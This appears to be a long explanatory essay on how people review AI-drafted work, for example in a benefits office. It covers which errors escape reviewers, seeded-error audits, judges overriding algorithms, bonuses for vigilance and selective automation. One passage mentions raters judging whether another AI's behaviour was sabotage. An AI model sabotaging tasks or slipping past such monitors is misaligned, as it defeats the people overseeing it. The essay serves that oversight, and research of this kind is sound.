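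Confident errors can also get through if an office sends people only the cases in which the AI seems unsure. Shi and colleagues tested a rule that used the human answer only when the human raters agreed with each other more than the model's five answers did. On unsafe robot tasks, the model sometimes gave the same wrong answer all five times. The rule then discarded 39 correct human answers that would have fixed Sonnet's errors and 18 that would have fixed Gemini's. In an office with such a rule, these errors would never reach a reviewer, however easy it was to disagree. When an error does reach a reviewer, they may check it less carefully if the AI sounds sure.

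### Errors that people make too

A reviewer is also unlikely to catch an error that they would have made themselves. In Shi and colleagues' data, unaided people were wrong on 37.5 percent of items and Sonnet on 34.7 percent. Both were wrong on 22 percent of items, compared with about 13 percent if their mistakes were unrelated. The correlation between mistakes was about 0.41 for people and either model and 0.60 for the two models, where 0 would mean unrelated mistakes and 1 identical ones. A second AI would therefore probably share more of the first one's mistakes than a person would.

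In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated educational videos. One video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. An AI reviewer caught the mistake, but the 12 people would presumably have missed it too if an AI had written the same sentence.

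An audit in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions and one invention in 50 AI-drafted notes. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the patients affected by the omissions, and in 21 of these 36 notes the physician had left out the same item. The invention described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and all but the least experienced of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it. The researchers suggest that the omitted items were easy to miss and not critical to safety. If so, some of these shared omissions may do little harm.

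### Rare errors

In the search model, reviewers catch a smaller share of rare errors than of common ones, because each minute spent looking for a rare error is less likely to find one. Levy and colleagues came closest to testing how expectations affect the search. In the first half of their study, clinicians selected the text themselves, and most then saw ten suggested labels. For one group, the researchers deleted the right label from some lists where the software would normally have included it. When the label was missing for this reason, these clinicians searched beyond the list 73 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for terms on which the software usually failed. They got both the text selection and the label right for 53 percent of the affected terms. The other groups, including one that saw no suggestions, got 76 percent right on the same terms, so clinicians did worse with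 a list that lacked the right label than with no list.

Those errors were unexpected but not rare. Review experiments generally include far more errors than a good AI system makes. Four of the seven emissions figures that counted were wrong. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a test model scored below 70 percent, so that people would have errors to correct. Reviewers who see frequent errors have reason to stay alert, so these catch rates may overstate how well people would catch errors from a system that is wrong once in a hundred drafts.

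### Errors that leave nothing to reject

Reviewers can catch a wrong statement more easily than an omission. A caseworker can compare a wrong rent figure in an AI draft with the tenancy agreement, but if the draft leaves out a second income, there is no figure to check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this argument about legal drafting. A lawyer can look up an invented citation in a database, but has to redo the research to discover that the draft missed a controlling precedent. Checking for omissions therefore takes about as long as working without AI.

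Evidence is mixed on whether people miss omissions more often than other errors. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. On average, they missed two thirds of the drafts with errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which surveys such figures, reports that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. In two other studies in the survey, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50 percent of omissions, and 12 radiologists found 62 percent on average. The radiologists only had to notice missing words, which is easier than noticing a missing fact.

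Levy and colleagues found a different problem, which is that people add less to work that is already partly done. Clinicians who started from pre-tagged notes tagged a median of 58 percent of the less obvious concepts that the software had left out, compared with 74 percent for those who started from blank notes. Only three people started from blank notes, but comparing each clinician with their own earlier work gives a similar result. Those with pre-tagged notes tagged 12 percent fewer of these concepts than before, while the others improved by 4 percent. The clinicians with pre-tagged notes didn't notice the effect, and all of them said the tags made it easier to find the rest, including one whose share fell from 63 to 37 percent.

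The two results are compatible. Biro and colleagues compared omissions with other errors in the same drafts, while Levy and colleagues compared people who had a draft with people who didn't. A draft can make people more likely to miss omissions even if omissions are no harder to catch than other errors.

AI reviewers have a clearer weakness in detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues tested them on 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error, checking whether they scored the note with the error lower. Guessing would succeed half the time. The reviewers succeeded 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63 percent when a fact was missing. They did better when they first listed the facts in the conversation between doctor and patient and then looked for each one in the note. That supports the idea that omissions are hard to find because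 the note contains no statement to check. Even so, the two best methods flagged only 25 and 37 percent of the notes with omissions.

Human review catches some kinds of errors much better than others. *For the record*, a review article on voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Speech recognition often produces wrong words, which reviewers can see on the page, but the same article reports that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

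### Building an escape profile

An office can measure which of its own AI's errors get past human reviewers. The result, called an escape profile, lists each type of error, how often reviewers catch it, and how much damage the missed errors do.

The office should define error types by what a reviewer has to do to find them, such as compare two numbers, read a clause or search for something missing. It then takes drafts it knows are correct and changes one thing in each. Someone who didn't make the change should confirm that the draft is now wrong and still reads naturally. This check is particularly important for omissions. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, 44 percent of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there in another form or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts appeared in more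 than one place. Similarly, a benefits draft might leave a second income off its list but still include it in the total.

The seeded drafts go into the ordinary queue, and the office again holds back their letters. Seeds should be scarce, because reviewers who notice more errors than usual will check more carefully. In the search model, if a 5-minute error appeared in 10 percent of drafts instead of 2 percent, reviewers would catch it 92 percent of the time instead of 58 percent, and the office would be measuring more care than they normally take. Giving each of 60 caseworkers one seeded error of each of three types requires 180 seeds. At one seed per hundred drafts, the test needs 18,000 drafts, which takes 15 working days if each caseworker reviews 20 a day.

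The results might look like this, with error rates that come from a separate blind audit of the AI's drafts:

| | Swapped digits | Misread rent | Missing income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 54 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 55% | 25% |
| 95% interval | 80–95% | 42–67% | 16–37% |
| Real errors per 1,000 AI drafts | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | 4 | 9 | 7.5 |
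| Damage per escaped error | 60 min | 300 min | 1,200 min |
| Total damage per 1,000 drafts | 240 min | 2,700 min | 9,000 min |

Missing incomes account for 14 percent of the AI's errors, 37 percent of the errors that get past review and 75 percent of the damage. The intervals assume that each caseworker sees only one error of each type. If caseworkers see several, the office needs more seeded errors for the same precision, because some people miss far more than others. In Levy and colleagues' study, one clinician accepted 8 percent of the wrong labels and another accepted 58 percent, and the difference had little to do with how well they tagged without suggestions.

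The error rates in the table may be less certain than the catch rates. Suppose the rate of 10 missing incomes per thousand drafts comes from an audit that found five in 500. The true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 23 per thousand, which would put the damage between about 3,000 and 21,000 minutes. Uncertainty about the catch rate gives a much narrower range of about 7,500 to 10,100 minutes. An office with a fixed budget might therefore learn more by auditing more drafts than by seeding more errors.

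An audit's rules also affect the mix of errors it reports. In three published audits of AI-drafted clinical notes cited by Fox and colleagues, omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of all errors. *One note in three* (2026), which examined 565 notes from three commercial systems, found a much smaller share. Its checking panel upheld only 6.1 percent of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6 percent of suspected fabrications. If the panel had upheld both at the higher rate, omissions would have been the largest group. An office has to define omissions before counting them, because a good letter also leaves things out.

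Rating the damage an AI error could do requires a written scale. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Scores without clear definitions can be close to arbitrary. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same facts, the models' agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models, given written criteria, reached 0.66.

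### Seeded errors in a teaching-video study

Dong and colleagues tested whether experts could tell when an AI reviewer was wrong. Their 12 experts first scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated how much they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had seeded errors by moving 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the seeded errors. Eight of these errors later proved unsuitable, which left 26.

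| | Number of seeds | Experts who disagreed with the AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Score too high | 9 | 51% |
| Score too low | 17 | 40% |
| All seeded errors | 26 | 44% |
| AI scores that were about right | 80 | 10% |

Smaller errors were more likely to pass review. Experts disagreed with 29 percent of seeds that were two points off, 41 percent of those three points off and 55 percent of those four points off.

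The study is too small to show reliably which errors get past reviewers. Twelve experts each judged 26 errors, giving 312 judgements, but judgements of the same error tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the 95 percent interval for the overall catch rate runs from about 34 to 54 percent. The difference in catch rate between scores that were too high and scores that were too low could be anywhere from 10 percentage points in one direction to 32 in the other, so it may be due to chance.

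Other features of the study probably made the errors easier to catch than in ordinary work. The experts had already watched and scored each video, so they had done most of the checking before they saw the AI's score. Dong and colleagues also removed seeded errors that required outside knowledge or on which experts had no clear consensus, and these are the kinds most likely to get past review. One researcher decided the correct scores after reading the AI's comments, although the results changed little when the researchers used only the experts' own scores.

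In this study, experts disagreed with the AI by giving it a low rating rather than by correcting it. They revised their own scores 21 percent of the time when the AI's score was a seeded error and 17 percent of the time when it was about right. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognize a bad output without changing their rating. But an expert who rejects the AI's score has no reason to change their own, so a low revision rate doesn't mean that errors got past review. A test of ordinary review should record the finished work.

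### What distorts a profile

Seeded errors are often too obvious, because the people who invent them think of clear mistakes and screening removes the ambiguous ones. It helps to reuse errors the AI has actually made, as Levy and colleagues did when they took their wrong spans from the output of two text-processing systems. But an office can reuse only the errors that somebody has found, which excludes the ones that are hardest to find.

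Reviewers who know about the test may check more carefully than usual. In a laboratory they may check less carefully because nothing depends on the result, as Levy and colleagues acknowledge about their own study. An office could tell a random half of its caseworkers that the queue contains seeded errors, then compare how many each half catches. If the informed half catches many more, the uninformed half's result better reflects ordinary work.

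The hardest distortion to detect occurs when auditors miss the same errors as reviewers. Suppose an AI makes 100 easy errors and 100 hard ones, and reviewers catch 90 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones. An auditor with the same abilities then checks the finished work and finds 9 of the 10 remaining easy errors and 16 of the 80 remaining hard ones. The office concludes that reviewers caught 110 of 135 errors, or 81 percent, when they actually caught 110 of 200, or 55 percent. For hard errors, the apparent catch rate is 56 percent, but the true rate is 20 percent. Seeding the work with known errors avoids this problem for the types of error the office thought to include, because the office knows where they are, but it still relies on the audit to estimate how often real errors occur.

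Different reviewers can find very different numbers of errors in the same material. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted clinical notes in which clinicians found errors in 6.2 percent of notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of the same notes. Either figure could be closer to the true rate, since the clinicians may have missed errors and the software may have flagged errors that weren't there.

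Combining auditors helps if they miss different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would also accumulate as an office added auditors.

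The reference answers can also be wrong. Fox and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 clinicians' reference notes with the conversations they summarized, and the models found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Shi and colleagues examined a case where raters seemed to have relied too much on an AI that called another AI's behavior suspicious. The behavior really was suspicious, but the official label seems to have recorded only whether the sabotage succeeded.

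In the benefits office, the safest audit is to have someone work out the payment from the original documents before they see the draft. This takes as long as doing the case by hand, so the office can do it only for a sample of cases. If auditors start from the draft, they may miss the second income for the same reason the caseworker did. Starting from the bank statements gives them a chance of finding it.

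## When to make disagreement cheaper and when not to

Reviewers override more of an AI system's drafts when disagreeing takes less work or exposes them to less blame. Some of the extra overrides fix errors and others spoil good drafts, so an office should find out which would be more common before it shortens the correction form or stops naming the people who use it.

### Judges who overrode an algorithm

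In a large mid-Atlantic US city, bail judges receive a report that scores each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. The report recommends release or detention, and judges can override it for any reason. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. The researchers estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone.

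Comparing raw misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges, who may choose to release riskier people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, the benchmark was the misconduct rate among the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did would match the benchmark, whatever share they released.

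The benchmark includes some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows whether they would have committed misconduct if released. Angelova and colleagues compared judges to estimate what the misconduct rate would be if everyone were released. The court's shift system in effect assigned judges to cases at random, so all judges saw a similar mix of defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80 percent of the defendants below some risk score, and 13 percent of those released commit misconduct. Another judge releases 90 percent, and 13.5 percent commit misconduct. A straight line through these two points gives 14 percent for a judge who releases everyone below that score. The researchers fitted such a line through the results of all 62 judges and repeated this for a range of risk scores.

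The algorithm recommended releasing just over 80 percent of defendants, and their estimated misconduct rate was 13.8 percent. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those committed misconduct. The estimated rate for all defendants was 14.7 percent, so releasing everyone would have lowered the rate of misconduct, though not the number of incidents. At the judges' own release rates, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 69 percent of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

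These figures depend heavily on the extended lines. Without them, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. But other ways of drawing the lines gave similar results, and so did other definitions of misconduct, including one that weighted each offense by its cost to society.

The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. More and less skilled judges overrode it about equally often and in similar cases, so the difference seems to come from how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less skilled gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a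 serious violent offense while on release.

The study is a reason not to assume that human overrides improve decisions. But nobody varied how hard it was to override the algorithm, so the results don't show what making it easier or harder would do. A caseworker who has to rewrite a letter to correct a draft probably needs a stronger suspicion of a mistake before making the change than a judge who can simply choose the other option.

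### Teachers who corrected too little

People can also disagree too little even when disagreeing takes almost no work. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10, with a list marking each of the student's five answers as right or wrong. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the fair grade was 8, while others saw only one, so the fair grade was 2. The researchers also randomly assigned teachers to read that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI system, then asked what grade the exercise deserved.

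When teachers were shown a grade that was too low and labeled as a colleague's, their own grades were on average 1.39 points away from the fair one. Labeling the grade as an AI's instead widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22 percent (95 percent interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). When the grade shown was too high, the AI label made no significant difference.

The teachers had the answers marked for them and only had to type a different number to disagree, so the effort of checking or correcting can't explain the effect of the label. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the AI's competence only after grading, and on average they rated it below the human colleague's. Whatever the reason for the effect, a shorter correction form would have done little to help these teachers.

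### What a reviewer knows and the AI doesn't

The main argument for making disagreement easy is that reviewers often have information the AI lacks. A caseworker may have learned in an interview that an applicant's partner has moved out, although the tenancy agreement still names both of them. Unless the caseworker can enter this before the software drafts the letter, it can affect the payment only through an override. If an override takes half an hour, the caseworker may skip it, and the applicant may get the wrong payment.

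The more skilled bail judges used information the algorithm lacked to improve on its decisions, while the less skilled ones had the same kind of information and used it badly. An office therefore has to check how the finished work turns out before deciding whether to make disagreement easier, because staff who know things the AI doesn't may still use that knowledge badly.

### A test for extra overrides

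Suppose an office tries a shorter correction form, and its caseworkers make more overrides as a result. Four quantities decide whether the extra overrides are worth having:

- a is the number of extra errors they fix.
- b is the number of extra right drafts they spoil.
- E is the damage from an error that gets through.
- S is the damage from spoiling a right draft.

The extra overrides do more good than harm when aE is greater than bS. Dividing both sides by the total number of extra overrides, a + b, and rearranging gives a condition on the share that fix an error:

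a ÷ (a + b) > S ÷ (E + S)

This is the earlier formula for the decision threshold, with the correction cost removed and the office's losses in place of the caseworker's. If an escaped error loses the office 300 minutes and a spoiled draft loses it 100, the extra overrides are worthwhile if more than 25 percent of them (100 ÷ (300 + 100)) fix an error. An override that replaces one wrong figure with another counts as neither a fix nor a spoiled draft, but it still takes time.

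Suppose the shorter form raises the catch rate from 40 to 55 percent, but also raises the share of right drafts that caseworkers spoil from 2 to 4 percent. It cuts the time for each correction from 15 minutes to 3. For every 1,000 drafts, the results depend on how often the AI is wrong:

| | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra errors fixed | 15 | 7.5 | 3 |
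| Extra right drafts spoiled | 18 | 19 | 19.6 |
| Share of extra overrides that fix an error | 45% | 28% | 13% |
| Damage avoided minus damage caused | 2,700 min | 350 min | −1,060 min |
| Correction time saved | 597 min | 389 min | 263 min |
| Net gain | 3,297 min | 739 min | −797 min |

The shorter form becomes less useful as the AI becomes more accurate, because people have fewer errors to fix and more good drafts to spoil. In this example, it does more harm than good once the AI's error rate falls below about 3.6 percent. An office that shortened its form for an early version of the software should repeat the test when the software improves.

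Judging the shorter form by all overrides, instead of the extra ones it adds, can give the wrong answer. With the long form and an AI that is wrong 2 percent of the time, caseworkers fix 8 errors per 1,000 drafts and spoil 19.6 correct drafts (2 percent of 980), so 29 percent of their overrides fix an error. That is above the 25 percent mark, but only 13 percent of the extra overrides fix an error. The threshold model predicts this gap because the extra overrides come from weaker suspicions.

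To find a and b, the office can give each form to a random half of its caseworkers and include some drafts with seeded errors and some that it knows are right. Damage is harder to estimate, particularly harm to applicants, but the office may not need exact values. If 45 percent of the extra overrides fix an error, the extra overrides do more good than harm unless a spoiled draft does at least about 80 percent as much damage as an escaped error.

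### Making checking easier

A shorter form leads caseworkers to act on weaker doubts, whereas easier checking helps them find out whether a doubt is justified. A caseworker who can open the rent clause with one click will fix more misread rents and change fewer correct figures that only looked suspicious. Because easier checking can both increase the errors fixed and reduce the drafts spoiled, it is more likely than a shorter form to pass the test.

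A trial of court review supports this, though it changed more than the ease of checking. When a company sues over a debt and the defendant doesn't respond, the company can ask the court for a default judgment. Only 6 percent of defendants respond in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so usually only the court checks the company's claim for mistakes. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages.

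In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), law students audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the company's request. They found that the court should have refused the request because of serious defects in 4 percent of cases, awarded less in 10 percent, and required the company to correct errors first in 32 percent.

The researchers then built an AI assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the supporting passage or table in the original file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster than those without it. The largest gains came on requirements that involve a long document search, where errors fell by up to 62 percent and time by up to 34 percent.

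The students without the assistant had no AI recommendations, so the study can't separate the value of the highlighted passages from the value of the recommendations. A third group with recommendations but no highlights would have shown how much the highlights helped by making checking easier. The students also had more time than court staff. The people who audited the 188 cases took 14.1 minutes per case. Even if the assistant saved a quarter of that time, an attorney who has four minutes per case would still need more than ten. Court staff might have to skip some of the checking that the assistant makes easier.

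### Shorter forms and less blame

The best available evidence on making correction easier is the emissions experiment, in which some reviewers could reject a figure without entering the right one. For every 100 participants, this added about 14 more mistaken rejections than caught errors. If a missed error and a mistaken rejection do equal damage, the easier version does more harm than good. It could be worthwhile if missed errors do more damage. For instance, if it led reviewers to catch 28 more errors but reject 42 more correct figures, a missed error would have to do more than 1.5 times as much damage as a mistaken rejection.

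No comparable experiment has counted both kinds of mistake after an employer reduced the blame for overrides. In theory, an employer could reduce blame with little loss of information by withholding the AI's recommendation in borderline cases. It could also stop listing overrides by name, or list a random sample of approvals beside them. Reducing blame for mistaken overrides lowers the threshold for overriding, just as a shorter form does, so people will also override on weaker suspicions.

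### Why paying for vigilance gets expensive

An office can pay people to take on the burden of disagreeing with an AI system instead of reducing that burden. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, who identified this problem, call it the human-AI contracting paradox. A company may rationally choose to go without human oversight and accept occasional failures, or even to use a less reliable AI because it keeps people more alert.

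A simple case shows why. Suppose a full check takes a caseworker 5 minutes, worth $2 in pay, and always reveals an error if there is one. The office pays a bonus of R for every finished draft that turns out to be right, and the AI is wrong with probability p. A caseworker who checks always earns the bonus. One who approves drafts unread earns it with probability 1 − p. Checking therefore adds only pR to the caseworker's average earnings, and is worth $2 of effort only if:

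R ≥ $2 ÷ p

The bonus has to be at least $20 a draft when the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, $200 at 1 percent and $2,000 at 0.1 percent. The office pays it on every correct draft, including those that needed no correction.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More complicated rules may slow this growth, but the required pay still rises without limit if it depends only on the accuracy of the finished work.

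Yin and colleagues propose paying people to catch seeded errors. If the office seeds errors in 5 percent of drafts and pays $40 for each one a caseworker corrects, checking adds an average of $2 per draft (0.05 × $40) to the caseworker's earnings. That makes checking worthwhile however rarely the AI makes mistakes on its own, and the bonuses cost the office at most $2 per draft on average. Caseworkers can't tell which errors are seeded without checking, so the bonus also makes them look for real ones.

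Paying only for verified corrections of real errors would also keep the average cost down. At a 1 percent error rate, a $200 bonus for each correction comes to $2 a draft. But a caseworker would have to check about a hundred drafts for each bonus, and many people would prefer a smaller, more regular reward. With seeded errors, the office can choose how often caseworkers have a chance to earn the reward, and it already knows the right answer.

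Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on polling and protein data, using simulated workers who behaved as the model assumes. The scheme reached the same statistical precision as other methods for roughly 70 to 80 percent less money, but nobody has shown that paid reviewers would respond the same way. The model also assumes that reviewers know how many errors the office seeds and never make a correct output wrong. Since a bonus for corrections can lead people to change correct drafts, the office should include drafts it knows are correct and reduce the bonus when caseworkers introduce errors into them.

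*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment in which even bonuses that varied with the context sometimes made people rely less on the AI when it was clearly better than they were. How much effort people make also depends on how capable they think the AI is, which *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines. A caseworker who thinks the AI never makes mistakes may still check its work for seeded errors, but only if they know that errors have been seeded.

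### Sending people only some of the cases

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, oversight takes less effort when people can tell where an AI is likely to fail. Selective automation applies this idea by letting the AI decide some cases alone and sending the others to people. People can't disagree with the AI in the automated cases, which is reasonable if their overrides there would do more harm than good.

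Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In the first stage, 1,501 US adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, and earned 35 cents for each right answer as well as chances in a lottery. They could search the web, and they saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that, for example, 70 percent of the statements with an estimate of 70 percent were true.

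Participants were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost the same as the 73.3 percent they would have achieved by always following the AI. But the comparison varied widely between cases. When the AI's estimate was 50 percent, following it would have been no better than guessing, and participants were right 62 percent of the time. When the estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, participants did worse than the AI because they overrode it too often.

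People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its estimate was 50 percent. Agarwal and colleagues found that this reduced effort had only a small effect on the quality of people's own information. The larger problem was that people overestimated how reliable that information was. They gave the AI's estimate about the right weight, so urging them to trust the AI more would not address the cause.

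From these results, the researchers predicted how accurate several arrangements would be:

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People judge every statement without the AI's estimate | 67.3% |
| The AI judges every statement | 73.3% |
| People judge every statement with the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| The AI judges when confident, and people judge the rest without its estimate | 74.8% |
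| The AI judges when confident, and people judge the rest with its estimate | 75.1% |

A second experiment with new participants tested all of these except full automation, along with a simplified version of the AI's estimate. The results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimate for the others made no significant difference to accuracy. Most of the benefit came from deciding whether the AI or a person should judge each statement.

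The gain from selective automation may shrink as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with estimates from the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The best arrangement would send a much smaller but still substantial share of statements to people, and it would be hardly more accurate than the AI alone. This comparison applies to untrained people checking facts they can look up, whereas a caseworker who has interviewed an applicant knows things that no version of the AI could find in the documents.

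Average accuracy also hides the weakness seen earlier in the robot tasks, where no person reviews the AI's confident errors. A benefits office would therefore need to continue blind audits of the automated letters and give more weight to errors that could make someone lose their home. To set its own cut-offs, it should group the audited drafts by the AI's confidence and, for each group, compare the damage from errors in the AI's drafts with the damage that remains after review.

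An office could also choose who reviews the doubtful drafts. Angelova and colleagues found that differences between bail judges lasted. A judge predicted from the first half of their cases to be one percentage point worse than the algorithm was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half. Experience didn't predict skill, and even with hundreds of cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to identify the best judges reliably. An office could measure its reviewers more directly with seeded drafts, because it knows the right answer to each one.

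### Choosing what to change

An office should first check whether human review improves its work. A blind audit of drafts before and after review shows how many errors caseworkers fix and how many correct drafts they spoil. If spoiling drafts does more harm than fixing errors prevents in some group of cases, making disagreement easier there will probably add to the harm. The office should automate those cases or send them to more skilled reviewers.

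Where review does help, the office can run three small trials, each of which reduces one part of the cost of disagreeing for a random group of caseworkers. One group gets a link from each figure to its source, another gets the short correction form, and the third makes overrides that supervisors can't trace to a name. All of them review the same mix of right drafts and seeded errors as a group for which nothing changes. With 100 wrong drafts and 900 right ones, and the same damage figures as before, the results might be:

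| | No change | Source links | Short form | No names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the cost reduced | None | Checking | Correction | Accountability |
| Errors fixed | 40 | 58 | 55 | 45 |
| Right drafts spoiled | 18 | 9 | 36 | 22 |
| Damage avoided compared with no change | – | 6,300 min | 2,700 min | 1,100 min |

Source links and the short form raise the catch rate by similar amounts, but the links avoid more than twice as much damage because caseworkers also spoil fewer drafts with the links. This office should add the links first, as long as they don't take more time than they save. It should then retest the short form with the links in place, because caseworkers who can check their suspicions may spoil fewer drafts with it.

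Some of the effort of disagreeing is hard to reduce. Finding a missing income may take 20 minutes of reading, however well the software displays the bank statements. If such errors do enough damage to justify the time, the office can pay reviewers bonuses for finding omissions it has planted, or make the search a separate task for a few people who have time for it.

If none of the three changes raises the catch rate, the cost of disagreeing probably isn't stopping caseworkers from correcting errors. They may believe the incorrect drafts, as some of the Greek teachers seem to have done, or lack the knowledge to recognize them. The office can then tell a random half of its staff how often the AI is wrong on each type of case, train the other half in the benefit rules, and see which group catches more errors.
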